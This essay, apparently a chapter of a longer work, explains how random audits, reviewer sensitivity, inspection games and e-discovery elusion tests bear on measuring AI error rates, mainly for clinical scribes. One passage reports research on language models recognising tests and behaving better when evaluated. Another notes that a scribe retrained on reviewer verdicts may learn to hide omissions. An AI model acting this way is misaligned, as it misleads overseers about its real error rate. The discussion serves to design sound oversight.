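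Experts then have to check which reported errors are real. In November 2026, a widely shared post claimed that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. For *In defense of astrophysics*, Durrett (2026) asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to look at a few of them in papers Torrey knew. Torrey judged the first to be a slightly generous description of results that the evidence supported, not an error. Durrett concludes that many of the 872 are the model's own mistakes, but a few hand-picked cases aren't enough to estimate how many.

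If a hospital knows both s and f, it can rearrange the equation to recover the true rate:

p = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

In the example, this gives (0.0565 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05), or 1%. Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests. It works poorly when errors are rare because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small mistake in the false-alarm rate f changes the result a lot. If f were 4%, the same reports would give an estimate of 2.5%, and if f were 6%, the estimate would be negative. To measure a 5% false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point, the hospital would need about 7,300 notes that it already knew to be correct.

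It is usually better to have a second expert check each reported error. If the second expert rejects the false alarms, the hospital no longer needs to know f, and

estimated errors = confirmed errors / s

Bianchi and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used an AI checker to look for mistakes in published AI papers, and experts confirmed 263 of the 316 it reported. In a separate test, the checker found 60.0% of 90 planted mistakes. Dividing 263 by 0.60 gives an estimate of about 438 mistakes in the published papers, of which the checker missed about 175. With only 90 planted mistakes, the catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%, which would put the total between about 375 and 525. Litvak points out that this method can't estimate how many errors of a certain kind exist if reviewers never catch that kind.

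Reviewers may also notice an error without fixing it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on payments in the US food assistance programme. When people reviewed only the cases flagged by AI, 17 jurisdictions reached the target if reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors they were shown, and 21 did if they corrected all of them.

### Reviewers miss more when errors are rare

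Reviewers can miss a larger share of errors as the outputs improve. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search for targets in images that imitated airport baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed about 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*. People who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they report a target.

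Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same cases in a session where half the mammograms showed cancer, they missed 12%. Wolfe and other colleagues found the same effect in newly trained airport screeners.

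Participants in all of these experiments searched images, so the effect may be larger or smaller for physicians reading text. If it were the same size as in the baggage experiment, sensitivity would fall from 93% to 70%, and the number of clean reviews needed for a 1% bound would rise from 321 to 427.

The effect could also exaggerate a vendor's progress. Suppose an update cuts the error rate from 5% to 1%, and physicians, who now see fewer errors, notice 60% of them instead of 90%. The reported rate falls from 4.5% to 0.6%. The hospital would conclude that the update cut the error rate by a factor of 7.5, when it actually cut it by a factor of 5.

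### Reading a draft that already has an answer

A physician who reviews a scribe's note usually starts by reading it, and a fluent draft can influence what the physician believes happened, an effect called *anchoring*. Hudes, in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, describes a 2026 preprint in which 225 physicians made decisions about written neurocritical-care cases with AI advice attached. Physicians made a harmful decision 49.4% of the time when the researchers deliberately steered the advice towards a harmful choice, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound. Only two of the 225 detected the manipulation.

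This is strong evidence that medical training alone doesn't protect a reader from text that is plausible but wrong. It doesn't mean that physicians would miss half of a scribe's errors, because the researchers had designed the bad advice to mislead, and the physicians were treating imaginary patients rather than auditing a document.

Anchoring also distorts the human labels a hospital uses to measure its AI's accuracy. Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer writing in Hindustan Times, describes an experiment in which paid online workers labelled texts with or without a model's suggestions. The suggestions didn't make the workers faster, but did make them more confident and moved their labels closer to the model's. When the researchers scored the same model against those labels, it appeared more accurate.

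A hospital can reduce anchoring by having the physician listen to the recording and write down the medications, doses, allergies and plan before opening the draft. This takes longer, but it should also expose omissions, though only of those items. The hospital should also hide the AI judge's verdict. If physicians know the judge passed a note, they may read it less carefully, and the random sample of unflagged notes depends on careful reading.

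### When experts disagree

Reviewers sometimes disagree about what counts as an error. Tallam gives the example of a public-service chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a benefit but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer marks the answer correct because every statement in it is true, while another marks it wrong because a citizen who relied on it would apply too late. Neither has overlooked anything, so giving them more time won't resolve the disagreement. Someone has to decide whether such omissions count as errors, and then reviewers have to recheck earlier answers under the new rule.

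When errors are rare, two reviewers can agree on a high percentage of items and still disagree about which ones are wrong. Suppose two physicians each read the same 300 notes. One marks 12 as wrong, the other marks nine, and five of the notes are marked by both. They agree on 289 of the 300 notes, or 96%, but on only five of the 16 that at least one of them marked wrong. The error rate is 1.7% if a note counts as wrong only when both physicians mark it, and 5.3% if one mark is enough.

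*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) lists low agreement between reviewers among the well-known problems of peer review. Tallam cites an analysis of 284 papers that evaluated long AI-generated texts. More than half of the papers didn't say whether their human reviewers agreed, and fewer than a third explained how they resolved disagreements.

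### Measuring sensitivity with planted errors

A hospital can measure its own physicians' sensitivity by planting errors in copies of some correct notes, mixing these with other notes, and counting how many of the planted errors the physicians find. It must keep the altered copies out of patients' files. If the physicians find 70 of 100 planted errors, their sensitivity is probably between 60% and 79%, and a cautious hospital would plan for 60%. It would also divide its 5% risk of a false conclusion equally between the estimate of sensitivity and the bound on the error rate. To show that the error rate is below 1%, it would then need to review 613 ordinary notes without finding an error, compared with 427 if it knew that sensitivity was exactly 70%.

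The prevalence effect makes it hard to decide how often to plant errors. If every fifth note contains one, 500 reviews are enough to test 100 planted errors, but physicians will find errors often and may become more alert than they are in ordinary work. Planting one in every 50 notes is more realistic but takes 5,000 reviews. For the same reason, Evans and colleagues needed nine months to get 100 cases into the normal workflow.

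Planted errors can also be too easy to find. Litvak's first set was so obvious that the models found almost all of them, and he had to make new ones, partly by deleting text. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a language model wrote contradictions into papers, and people rated 50 of the contradictions. The raters judged that 34% didn't fit coherently with the neighbouring sentences, although only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated. A reviewer may notice that a sentence is awkward without understanding the error in it.

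Real errors avoid this problem. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* collected 91 errors from 83 published papers, all serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction, and no model tested found more than about 21% of them. Those models are now old, so the figure doesn't show how much harder real errors are than planted ones. A collection like this also contains only errors that somebody noticed. A hospital that builds its test from patient complaints and pharmacy corrections will also leave out unnoticed errors, so it should add planted omissions of the kinds that rarely lead to a complaint.

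### Second readers and adjudicators

If two physicians read each note independently and each notices 70% of errors, at least one of them notices an error 91% of the time:

combined sensitivity = 1 − (1 − s)²

Having a second physician read each note is useful for correcting notes, but it is an inefficient way to bound the error rate. A 1% bound would take 656 readings if 328 notes are each read twice, but only 427 if each note is read once. The second reading is more useful for estimating how many errors both physicians missed.

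Suppose one physician finds 14 confirmed errors, the other also finds 14, and ten are the same. The second physician found ten of the first one's 14, which suggests a sensitivity of about 71%, and the estimated total is

14 × 14 / 10 = 19.6

Together the two physicians found 18 different errors, so they probably missed about two. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. The second physician must not see the first one's marks, because copying would increase the overlap and make the estimate of missed errors too low.

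The calculation assumes that the second physician is no more likely to find an error because the first one found it. If a lot has 20 obvious errors and 20 omissions that nobody notices, both physicians will find the same 20, and the formula will put the total at 20. The assumption was far off in Litvak's results, where all 11 systems missed the same seven errors out of 100. If the systems had missed errors independently, at the rates he reported, all 11 would have missed only about one error in 6,500.

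When two physicians disagree, a third can adjudicate, which removes many false alarms. But an adjudicator who sees only disputed notes will never see an error that both physicians missed. Repeated judgements can be consistent without being accurate. In Zubeldia and colleagues' experiment, three AI judges decided whether each review had caught each planted error. They were unanimous 93.5% of the time, and a further check with the full paper reversed only 2.7% of all verdicts. But the researchers compared the judges with a human on just one paper. A hospital should therefore also send its adjudicator a random sample of the notes that both physicians passed. The adjudicator should have the recordings and pharmacy records, and should not be told which notes were in dispute.

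## What random audits do to the producer

Reviews can also change the notes a hospital receives, because a vendor that expects to be reviewed has a reason to take more care. How much care the vendor takes depends on how likely a review is, how often reviews expose poor work, and what happens when they do.

### When cheating doesn't pay

Economists study this as an *inspection game*. In the standard version, set out by Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, a producer decides whether to break a rule and an inspector decides whether to check, and neither sees the other's choice first. Let q be the probability of an inspection, λ the chance that an inspection exposes a violation, l the gain from an undetected violation, and f the penalty for a detected one. Breaking the rule doesn't pay when the expected penalty exceeds the expected gain:

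q × λ × f > (1 − q × λ) × l

which is the same as

q > l / (λ × (l + f))

Suppose the vendor's contract requires a person to compare every note with the recording before delivery. Skipping this check saves the vendor $2 a note. One unchecked note in ten contains an error that the check would have fixed, and the hospital's physicians notice 70% of these errors when they review the notes, so λ is 7%. If the vendor pays $1,000 for each wrong note the physicians find, the hospital has to review more than 2 / (0.07 × 1,002), or 2.85%, of the notes to make skipping the check unprofitable. At a review rate of 2%, skipping a check would save the vendor nearly $2 and cost it an average of $1.40 in penalties.

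In a lot of 100,000 notes, 2.85% is about 2,850 reviews. Deterrence depends on the share of notes reviewed, whereas a bound on the error rate depends mostly on how many are reviewed. The 300 reviews that gave the hospital network its 1% bound cover 0.3% of the lot, and at that rate the penalty would have to be about $9,500 per wrong note. If the network weights its sample by possible harm, an ordinary note has a 0.15% chance of review, and the penalty would have to be about $19,000.

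Rejecting the whole lot is a better deterrent against wholesale cheating. A vendor that skips all 100,000 checks saves $200,000, but 300 reviews would then find about 21 wrong notes on average. The risk of losing a lot that is worth more than $200,000 should prevent this, though it is a much weaker deterrent against skipping only a few checks.

If physicians wrongly object to 5% of correct notes, a vendor that keeps its promise still pays about $1.40 a note in penalties at the 2.85% review rate, which it will probably add to its price. A second expert should therefore confirm each error before the hospital charges the vendor for it.

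The game has no stable outcome in which both sides always do the same thing. If the hospital reviews every note, the vendor behaves and the reviews look like a waste of money. If the hospital then stops, the vendor has a reason to cheat. Kolokoltsov and colleagues cite Tsebelis, who applied the game to criminal justice and argued that heavier penalties don't reduce crime in the long run because the authorities respond by enforcing the law less. A hospital could make the same mistake by raising the penalty and then cutting back on reviews. It can avoid this by writing a minimum review rate into the contract.

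### Why the vendor must not foresee the sample

If the hospital always reviewed Monday's notes, the vendor could limit its own checks to Mondays. Even a random schedule can become predictable if the producer can count inspections, a problem von Stengel (2014) analyses in *Recursive Inspection Games*.

Suppose an inspector can make one visit in four weeks, and the penalty for a detected violation equals the gain from an undetected one. By von Stengel's formula, the inspector should visit in the first week with probability 1/5. If the visit is still unused, the probability rises to 1/4 in the second week, 1/3 in the third, and 1 in the fourth. The visit therefore has a 20% chance of falling in each of the first three weeks and a 40% chance of falling in the last. A producer can still wait for the visit and cheat afterwards, which works 60% of the time.

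An inspector who publicly commits to the random schedule does better. Von Stengel shows that the producer then obeys the rules while any visits remain, but not after the last one.

A hospital can avoid the counting problem within a lot by drawing its sample after the vendor has delivered every note. By the time the vendor learns which notes the hospital chose, it has already written them all.

### Audits of village roads

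*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) describes the best-known field test of audits as a threat. The study covered 608 Indonesian villages that had each received a grant to surface a dirt road. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects. In randomly chosen subdistricts, officials told the villages before construction began that auditors would certainly come and would read out their findings at a public meeting. Engineers later dug ten samples from each finished road to estimate the materials used, and surveyors collected local prices and wages. Olken defined missing spending as the difference between the cost the village reported and the cost estimated from these data.

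Missing spending averaged 27.7% in the villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit and 19.2% in those that expected one, a difference of 8.5 percentage points. The estimate is fairly uncertain. One of Olken's alternative calculations reduced it to 4.8 points, which could be due to chance. But when he included smaller works such as culverts, all his calculations gave about nine points.

The threat itself seems to have produced the effect. Some villages received a visit during construction and others only after the engineers had measured the road, and Olken found no significant difference between them.

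Nearly a fifth of the spending was still missing even though an audit was certain. The auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages, but most concerned paperwork, such as missing receipts, and few if any would have supported a prosecution. In terms of the inspection game, q rose to 100% while λ and f stayed low. An earlier version of the study estimated that missing spending fell to about 6% in audited villages where the head faced an election within two years and so had more to lose.

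Some of the corruption may also have changed form. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, and the auditors didn't check whom the project had hired. Olken regards this as only suggestive evidence of nepotism, because relatives might also have been more reliable workers. Similarly, if physicians look only for false statements, a vendor could put less effort into preventing omissions.

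The audits cost about $335 per village and reduced theft by about $468. Olken suggests that auditing 25% or 50% of projects might bring most of the benefit for less money, but the experiment compared only 4% with 100%. The experiment therefore supports the idea that the threat of an audit changes behaviour, but it does not show that a small random chance of an audit would change it too.

### Audits of tax returns

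Each year, the British tax authority randomly audits about 0.04% of the people who file a return, without telling them that it chose them at random. *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (Advani, Elming and Shaw, 2019) uses tax records to examine what happens after these audits, comparing people selected over about a decade with others who were eligible but not selected.

The audits found that 36% of people had underpaid, and the average audit brought in £826. Over the next five years, an audited person reported about £1,230 more tax than a comparable unaudited one, or 1.5 times the amount the audit recovered directly. In the published version of the study, Advani, Elming and Shaw (2023) attribute 60% to 65% of the revenue from audits to these changes in reporting. An auditor who counts only the errors corrected directly would therefore miss more than half of the benefit.

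Only people whose returns contained errors changed what they reported. Advani and colleagues think the main cause was the information the authority gained, not fear. Once the authority knows how large someone's pension is, a later return that understates it is easy to spot. The effect lasted longest for pensions, which change little from year to year, and faded quickly for self-employment income. The researchers could see that people reported more, but couldn't check whether the later returns were correct.

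Beer, Kasper and colleagues (2019) report less encouraging evidence in *Do Audits Deter or Provoke Future Tax Noncompliance?* Among about 7,500 self-employed Americans, they found that audits could either strengthen or weaken later compliance. Those who had to pay additional tax reported an estimated 64% more taxable income in the first year after the audit. Because these were ordinary enforcement audits, it is harder to separate their effect from the reasons those taxpayers were chosen.

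### What an audit can change in an AI system

Like villagers and taxpayers, the people who run an AI vendor have money and reputations to lose, so a contract with penalties can influence whether they pay for human checks, test an update before releasing it, or quietly switch to a cheaper model. The inspection game fits these decisions well.

The threat of punishment that seems to have worked in Indonesia has no obvious equivalent for an AI scribe, because a model can't be fined. A scribe with fixed weights and a fixed prompt will keep making the same kinds of errors until someone acts on the audit results. The hospital can withdraw the scribe, the vendor can rewrite the prompt, or the developer can retrain the model on corrected notes.

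Retraining is more like the tax audits, where people changed their behavior only if the audit had found an error. A clean sample gives the developer nothing to correct. If 1% of notes are wrong, 300 reviews produce about three corrected examples, which is very little to train on. The developer would need to combine many samples or add reviews of notes that seem likely to be wrong.

The incentive to please the reviewer also remains, because training on physicians' verdicts rewards notes that physicians accept. If physicians regularly miss omissions, the retrained scribe may make fewer visible errors while omitting as much as before, or more.

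### When correction afterwards is enough

In *Low stakes alignment*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions" and only the average over a long period matters. Developers can then safely correct a model after it makes mistakes, training it on the decisions that actually arise without anticipating every difficult case. When the inputs change, the model may do badly for a while, but continued training adapts it before the losses add up to much.

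Christiano states this as a limit on total loss. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, k the number of decisions the model makes before training catches up, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a model that does what people want throughout, within a constant multiple of

ρ × k × √T

This limit grows with the square root of the number of decisions, so quadrupling the decisions doubles the limit and halves the limit on average loss per decision. Mathematicians have proved limits of this kind for simple learning problems, but not for neural networks. Christiano gives informal reasons to expect similar limits for neural networks and says he would revise his view if experiments showed otherwise.

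Random review fits into this argument because the training signal only has to be right on average. Verdicts on a random sample are right on average if the reviewers judge correctly, and a smaller sample slows learning without biasing it. Christiano considers the judging the hard part. His argument assumes a good measure of what people want from each decision, and he doesn't claim that anyone has one.

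The limit is useful only if ρ × k, the most damage the model could do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. Suppose it takes two weeks to review a sample and retrain the scribe. At 4,800 notes a day, k is 67,200. If a wrong note costs at most $50 to fix, ρ × k is about $3.4 million, which covers the case where every note is wrong. If one note can cause $1 million of harm, ρ × k is about $67 billion, and the limit is too high to be useful.

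The argument doesn't cover irreversible errors, because retraining can stop a scribe from repeating a tenfold overdose but can't help the patient who has already received one. Such errors are also rare, so a random sample probably won't include one in time to prompt the retraining. Christiano treats catastrophes as a separate part of the alignment problem and finds that part harder even to define. A hospital can lower the stakes of some errors by making them reversible, as the pharmacist's check on medication orders does.

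Low stakes for each decision do not guarantee safety either. Christiano warns that a situation can deteriorate in many tiny steps that people don't understand. A scribe might gradually start describing patients as slightly sicker than they are, with each note still defensible by itself. Physicians who read one note at a time would accept them all, so the hospital would also need to compare average severity from month to month.

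### Whether the model can tell a test from real use

Computing an error bound from a sample and training on that sample both depend on the reviewed notes being like the unreviewed ones. Random selection makes them alike on average, provided the producer can't treat the two groups differently.

Suppose the hospital tests a new version of the scribe on 300 prepared recordings and requires every note to be right. A scribe that makes errors in 2% of notes has a 0.2% chance of passing. If it detects the test and makes errors in only 0.1% of those notes, its chance rises to 74%, although it still makes errors in 2% of patients' notes.

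Researchers call the ability to recognise a test *evaluation awareness*. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites findings that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognise tests of its alignment and often understood exactly what they were for. In *EvalDetectBench*, a project with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 language models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

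The difference between test prompts and real ones also shows up in models' internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on this activity could tell the two apart, though imperfectly, in all six models studied.

Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they notice one unprompted and act on it. They do cite experiments in which researchers altered the internal activity linked to awareness of being tested and the models' safety-related behaviour changed. Their examples of real use came from public collections, which may not resemble any one company's traffic, and many of the tests were short benchmark questions that look little like a patient visit. The results are good evidence that a model's score on a prepared test may not carry over to ordinary use, but they don't show how large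 the gap is for a clinical scribe.

Drawing the sample after delivery removes this cue. When the scribe writes a note, nobody has decided whether a physician will review it, so nothing in the recording or the prompt can show which notes the hospital will later choose. A scribe that behaves differently in tests will write all of these notes in its usual way, and the sample will reflect that. The hospital should also save a copy of each note at delivery, so that the vendor can't correct the chosen notes before the physicians see them.

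This solution isn't available before release, when no notes have been delivered. Developers can get closer to real use by replaying old conversations, as Williams and colleagues did at OpenAI. But Li and colleagues found that the model that wrote the original conversation still affected how test-like the conversation appeared, even after they regenerated the last nine messages. A hospital can compare a new scribe's error rate on prepared recordings with its rate in the first delivered lot. If the rate in the delivered lot is much higher, the scribe may have recognised the test, or the prepared recordings may have been easier.

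## Records from litigation, platforms, medicine and government

Litigants have sampled machine-coded documents since at least 2012, when US magistrate judge Andrew Peck first approved computer-assisted review. The side requesting the documents has good reason to look for gaps, so litigation has produced unusually detailed records of how people design and dispute these samples.

### Why a low elusion rate can hide poor recall

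US lawyers call a document *responsive* if it is relevant to the other side's requests. In *technology-assisted review* (TAR), lawyers code some documents as responsive or not, and a program learns from these examples to rank the rest. The lawyers read from the top of the ranking until they are finding few responsive documents. Generative AI tools follow written instructions instead of learning from coded examples.

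Most documents are marked irrelevant, and lawyers call these the *null set*. They check it with an *elusion test*, in which they read a random sample of the set. The share of the sample that turns out to be responsive is the elusion rate. A federal court in Illinois set out these definitions in *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al*. For an AI judge, the elusion rate is the error rate among the outputs it did not flag.

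The other side usually cares more about *recall*, the share of all responsive documents that the review found:

recall = found / (found + elusion rate × size of the null set)

Suppose a company collects one million emails. Its review picks out 50,000, all of them responsive, and a sample suggests that 1% of the other 950,000 are also responsive. This 1% is the elusion rate. It implies that the review missed about 9,500 responsive emails, so its recall is about 50,000 / 59,500, or 84%. The table shows recall at the same elusion rate when the review finds more or fewer emails.

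| Responsive emails found | Null set | Missed at 1% elusion | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 700,000 | 7,000 | 98% |
| 50,000 | 950,000 | 9,500 | 84% |
| 10,000 | 990,000 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 2,000 | 998,000 | 9,980 | 17% |

If 1% of the million emails were responsive, a program that marked every email irrelevant would also have an elusion rate of 1%, but its recall would be zero.

Lawyers still negotiate limits on elusion. In July 2026, a California court entered an agreed protocol in James v. Cerebras Systems that covers generative AI. According to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026), the protocol sets a 95% confidence level for sampling the null set and a maximum elusion rate of 3%, and it requires logs of how the prompts changed. By itself, the 3% limit would allow the company that found 10,000 emails to miss another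 29,700, a recall of 25%.

Sample size depends on both the confidence level and the margin of error. Sidley, a law firm, describes a 2024 dispute in Tremblay v. OpenAI over whether to test recall or elusion. The plaintiffs wanted 98% confidence with a margin of 2 percentage points, and OpenAI wanted 95% with a margin of 5. The usual formula, which assumes the worst case of a 50% rate, gives a sample of 3,382 documents for the plaintiffs' proposal and 385 for OpenAI's.

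If the smaller sample in the review that found 50,000 emails contains four responsive emails, about 1%, the 95% interval for elusion is 0.3% to 2.6%, and recall could be from 67% to 95%. If the larger sample contains 35 responsive emails, also about 1%, the range for recall narrows to 79% to 88%.

### Documents that people read and misjudged

If lawyers take the elusion sample only from unread documents, they will miss any responsive documents that a person read and marked irrelevant. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an ACEDS article by the consultant Douglas Forrest, illustrates this with a hypothetical collection of five million documents.

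| Group | Documents | Sampled | Responsive in the sample | Estimated responsive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read and marked responsive | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Read and marked irrelevant | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Never read | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

The elusion rate among the unread documents is 2%. A party that samples only those documents assumes its reviewers were right about all the others and reports a recall of 250,000 / 330,000, or 76%. Using all three samples lowers the estimate to 225,000 / 605,000, or 37%. Sampling error is small by comparison, with a 95% margin of about 3 percentage points on the lower figure.

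Forrest's example assumes poor reviewers, who recognize only 43% of the responsive documents they read. But he also cites a 2024 comparison by O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, based on a real review of 169,000 documents. In the five results he quotes, the elusion-only estimates of recall were 94%, 89%, 40%, 67% and 91%, while samples from all the documents gave 65%, 69%, 24%, 42% and 55%. One of the researchers, Maura Grossman, had designed the court protocol that uses this wider kind of sample, so she had a stake in the method the study supports.

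A 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave found the same kind of gap. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that two reviews covered the same 45,004 documents from a public archive of opioid litigation. A generative AI tool, Relativity aiR for Review, found 88% of the responsive documents, and a team of 24 people working with TAR found 64%. Yet the team's elusion sample had contained no responsive documents, and its software had reported 100% recall. A clean sample doesn't strictly establish 100% recall, as the rule of three shows. The 64% figure came from an expert's blind review of a random sample of the whole collection, which included documents the team had read and misjudged.

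The Redgrave study is good evidence that an elusion test can miss human errors. It is weaker evidence that AI reviews documents better than people do, because it covers one archive, one definition of responsiveness and one expert's view of the right answers.

### The Broiler Chicken protocol

Courts in later cases have copied a protocol from an antitrust case about the price of chicken. Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, ordered the parties to validate their reviews with a method written by Grossman, whom the court had appointed as special master. When a party believes it has found substantially all the responsive documents, it takes these steps:

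1. It divides the collection into documents marked responsive, documents that a person marked irrelevant, and documents that TAR excluded from human review.
2. It draws 500 documents at random from each of the first two groups and 2,000 from the excluded documents. If it didn't use TAR, it draws 500 documents marked responsive and 2,500 marked irrelevant.
3. It mixes the 3,000 documents and removes every sign of their earlier coding. A lawyer who knows the case then codes them all.
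4. It calculates recall from all the groups. The other side receives the figures and a copy of each responsive document in the sample that it hadn't already been promised, unless the document is privileged.
5. The two sides discuss whether the review is substantially complete. If they disagree, the special master decides, and the party may have to continue the review and repeat the validation.

Mixing the documents helps keep the lawyer alert, because the lawyer can't assume that every document in the pile is irrelevant. In Forrest's example, 690 of the 3,000 documents (23%) are responsive, compared with 2% in a sample of the unread documents alone. The higher rate should limit the prevalence effect.

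The recall estimate also doesn't change if the lawyer misses the same share of responsive documents in every group, because the estimates of found and missed documents shrink by the same proportion. But it will be too high if responsive documents are harder to recognize in the groups marked irrelevant, which seems likely because a person or a program has already passed over them.

The protocol has no acceptance number. Under the protocol, recall of around 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, but a review can fail with higher recall or pass with lower. The parties must also consider whether the missed documents are new and important or just duplicates. In an antitrust case, one email in which competitors agree on a price could matter more than a thousand copies of an industry newsletter. But if that email is one of four million unread documents, a sample of 2,000 has only a 0.05%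 chance of including it.

The protocol also assumes that the collection was complete before the review began. Parties often use search terms to reduce a collection first, and overall recall is then the product of the recall at each stage. If the search terms capture 50% of the responsive documents and TAR finds 70% of those, the whole process finds 35%.

In April 2025, a court in the Insulin Pricing litigation rejected a defendant's plan to validate TAR with an elusion sample alone. It ordered the defendant to follow the Broiler Chicken protocol, citing concerns about "opaque and potentially unreliable recall calculations". According to ACEDS, a court overseeing claims of sexual assault by Uber drivers had also rejected an elusion-only plan and required the same three samples. Forrest has advised plaintiffs' lawyers in both cases.

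### Rulings on generative AI review

Cameron (2026) wrote in *Comment* in March that no court had yet issued an opinion on generative AI for document review. He had just watched a mock hearing at a legal technology conference, where the judge accepted an AI review because of its recall and precision. Precision is the share of documents marked responsive that really are responsive. Cameron thought the problem was relying on these familiar measures.

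In Schulte v. LinkedIn, an antitrust case in California, LinkedIn planned to use Relativity aiR to decide which of 204,444 documents were responsive. People would check samples from each category of the AI's decisions instead of reading every document. The plaintiffs asked for the elusion estimates, the document error rate and the number of people checking the AI's predictions, but Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused the request on June 30.

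Her order treated these requests as "discovery on discovery", an inquiry into how the other side had searched. According to the New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026), courts allow this only when a party shows a specific deficiency, not speculation. The plaintiffs had pointed to the size of the collection, but the court found that "the number of documents in the target population alone" did not justify the request, as eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) reports. The existing protocol required LinkedIn to disclose that it was using TAR, and LinkedIn had done so.

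DLA Piper (2026) calls this the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final decisions on responsiveness. Peck, who now works at the firm, co-wrote that analysis. But the plaintiffs never challenged the use of AI, and the order doesn't bind other courts. The public record doesn't include the size of LinkedIn's samples, the number of reviewers or the errors they found, so nobody outside the company can judge how well the AI performed.

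ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* points out that only the producing party has the data to measure elusion, but the other side must show a gap before it can see the results. Forrest suggests looking for gaps indirectly, by using AI to find reports that emails mention but the production lacks, or to compare the production with regulatory filings and documents from third parties. These searches can prove that something is missing, but they can't estimate recall, because the missing documents they find aren't a random sample.

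A sample of 3,000 documents, as in Broiler Chicken, would have been a modest burden for LinkedIn because it is 1.5% of the 204,444 documents. Parties who want such figures would do better to negotiate for them at the start. *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (Minerva26, 2026) contrasts the LinkedIn plaintiffs with the parties in Cerebras, who agreed to exchange prompts, validation results and elusion rates. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) describes the LinkedIn ruling as reassuring for producing parties "for now", and a case without an existing protocol could turn out differently.

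A British tribunal was more cautious in Gormsen v. Meta Platforms in December 2025, neither requiring nor prohibiting AI-assisted review. According to ComplexDiscovery, it considered such review acceptable as a supplement to human review under rigorous checks, but questioned whether language models could handle a case that large.

### Platforms that sample views

Social media companies sample what their users see to estimate *prevalence*, the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. For Meta, which owns Facebook, the lot is all the views in a quarter. Meta samples these views, taking more from places where violations seem likely, and reviewers label the content. Meta relaxed its moderation rules in January 2025. It estimated that bullying and harassment accounted for 0.07% to 0.08% of Facebook views that quarter, compared with 0.06% to 0.07% in the previous quarter.

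Sampling views instead of posts is like an auditor sampling dollars instead of invoices. A post that a million people see is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post that one person sees. This suits a measure of public exposure, but a death threat sent to one person hardly affects the figure, however much harm it does.

Meta publishes these ranges without the number of views sampled. If 0.07% to 0.08% is a 95% interval from a simple random sample, reviewers would have had to label about 1.2 million views. Sampling more heavily where violations are likely would reduce that number. For rarer content such as terrorism, Meta has often found too few examples to estimate prevalence. It has then reported only an upper limit, such as 0.05% of views, or 500,000 per billion.

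Prevalence depends on what users post as well as on how well the platform moderates it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires more direct measures of moderation. Platforms that use automated moderation must publish indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. The largest platforms must do this twice a year, with accuracy broken down by official EU language. Since July 2025, companies have had to collect data for a common reporting template, and the first reports in that format were due in early 2026.

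The Act doesn't set a sample size or require every platform to calculate its error rate from a random sample. A platform could therefore base the rate on the removals it reverses on appeal. That figure would leave out mistaken removals nobody appealed and all harmful posts the system failed to remove. To estimate both kinds of error, a platform would need random samples of the posts it removed and the posts it left up.

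### Clinical notes

Of the 356 Davis notes that Taylor and colleagues chose, 5.3% had a potentially serious error. Even if they had chosen the notes at random, the 95% interval for that rate would be 3.2% to 8.2%.

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari et al., 2025), doctors compared 450 AI-written notes with transcripts of the consultations. They found invented content in 191 of the notes' 12,999 sentences, or 1.47%. They also found 1,712 omissions among the 49,590 transcript sentences, or 3.45%. They classed 84 of the inventions and 286 of the omissions as major.

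| | Davis notes | Asgari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | 356 | 450 |
| Reviewers | Physicians who had seen the patients | Doctors who compared notes with transcripts |
| Errors per note | 0.40 | 4.2, of which 3.8 were omissions |
| Serious errors | In 5.3% of notes | 0.82 major errors per note |

The doctors with transcripts recorded about ten times as many errors per note as those relying on memory. Some of that gap must come from differences in the AI systems and in the definitions of an error. But checking a transcript sentence by sentence probably also reveals omissions that a physician working from memory would miss.

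The same notes can look much better or worse depending on whether errors are counted per sentence or per note. These notes averaged 29 sentences, with an invention rate of 1.47% per sentence. If the inventions were spread independently, about 35% of the notes would contain at least one. A hospital should ask a vendor which unit its advertised error rate uses.

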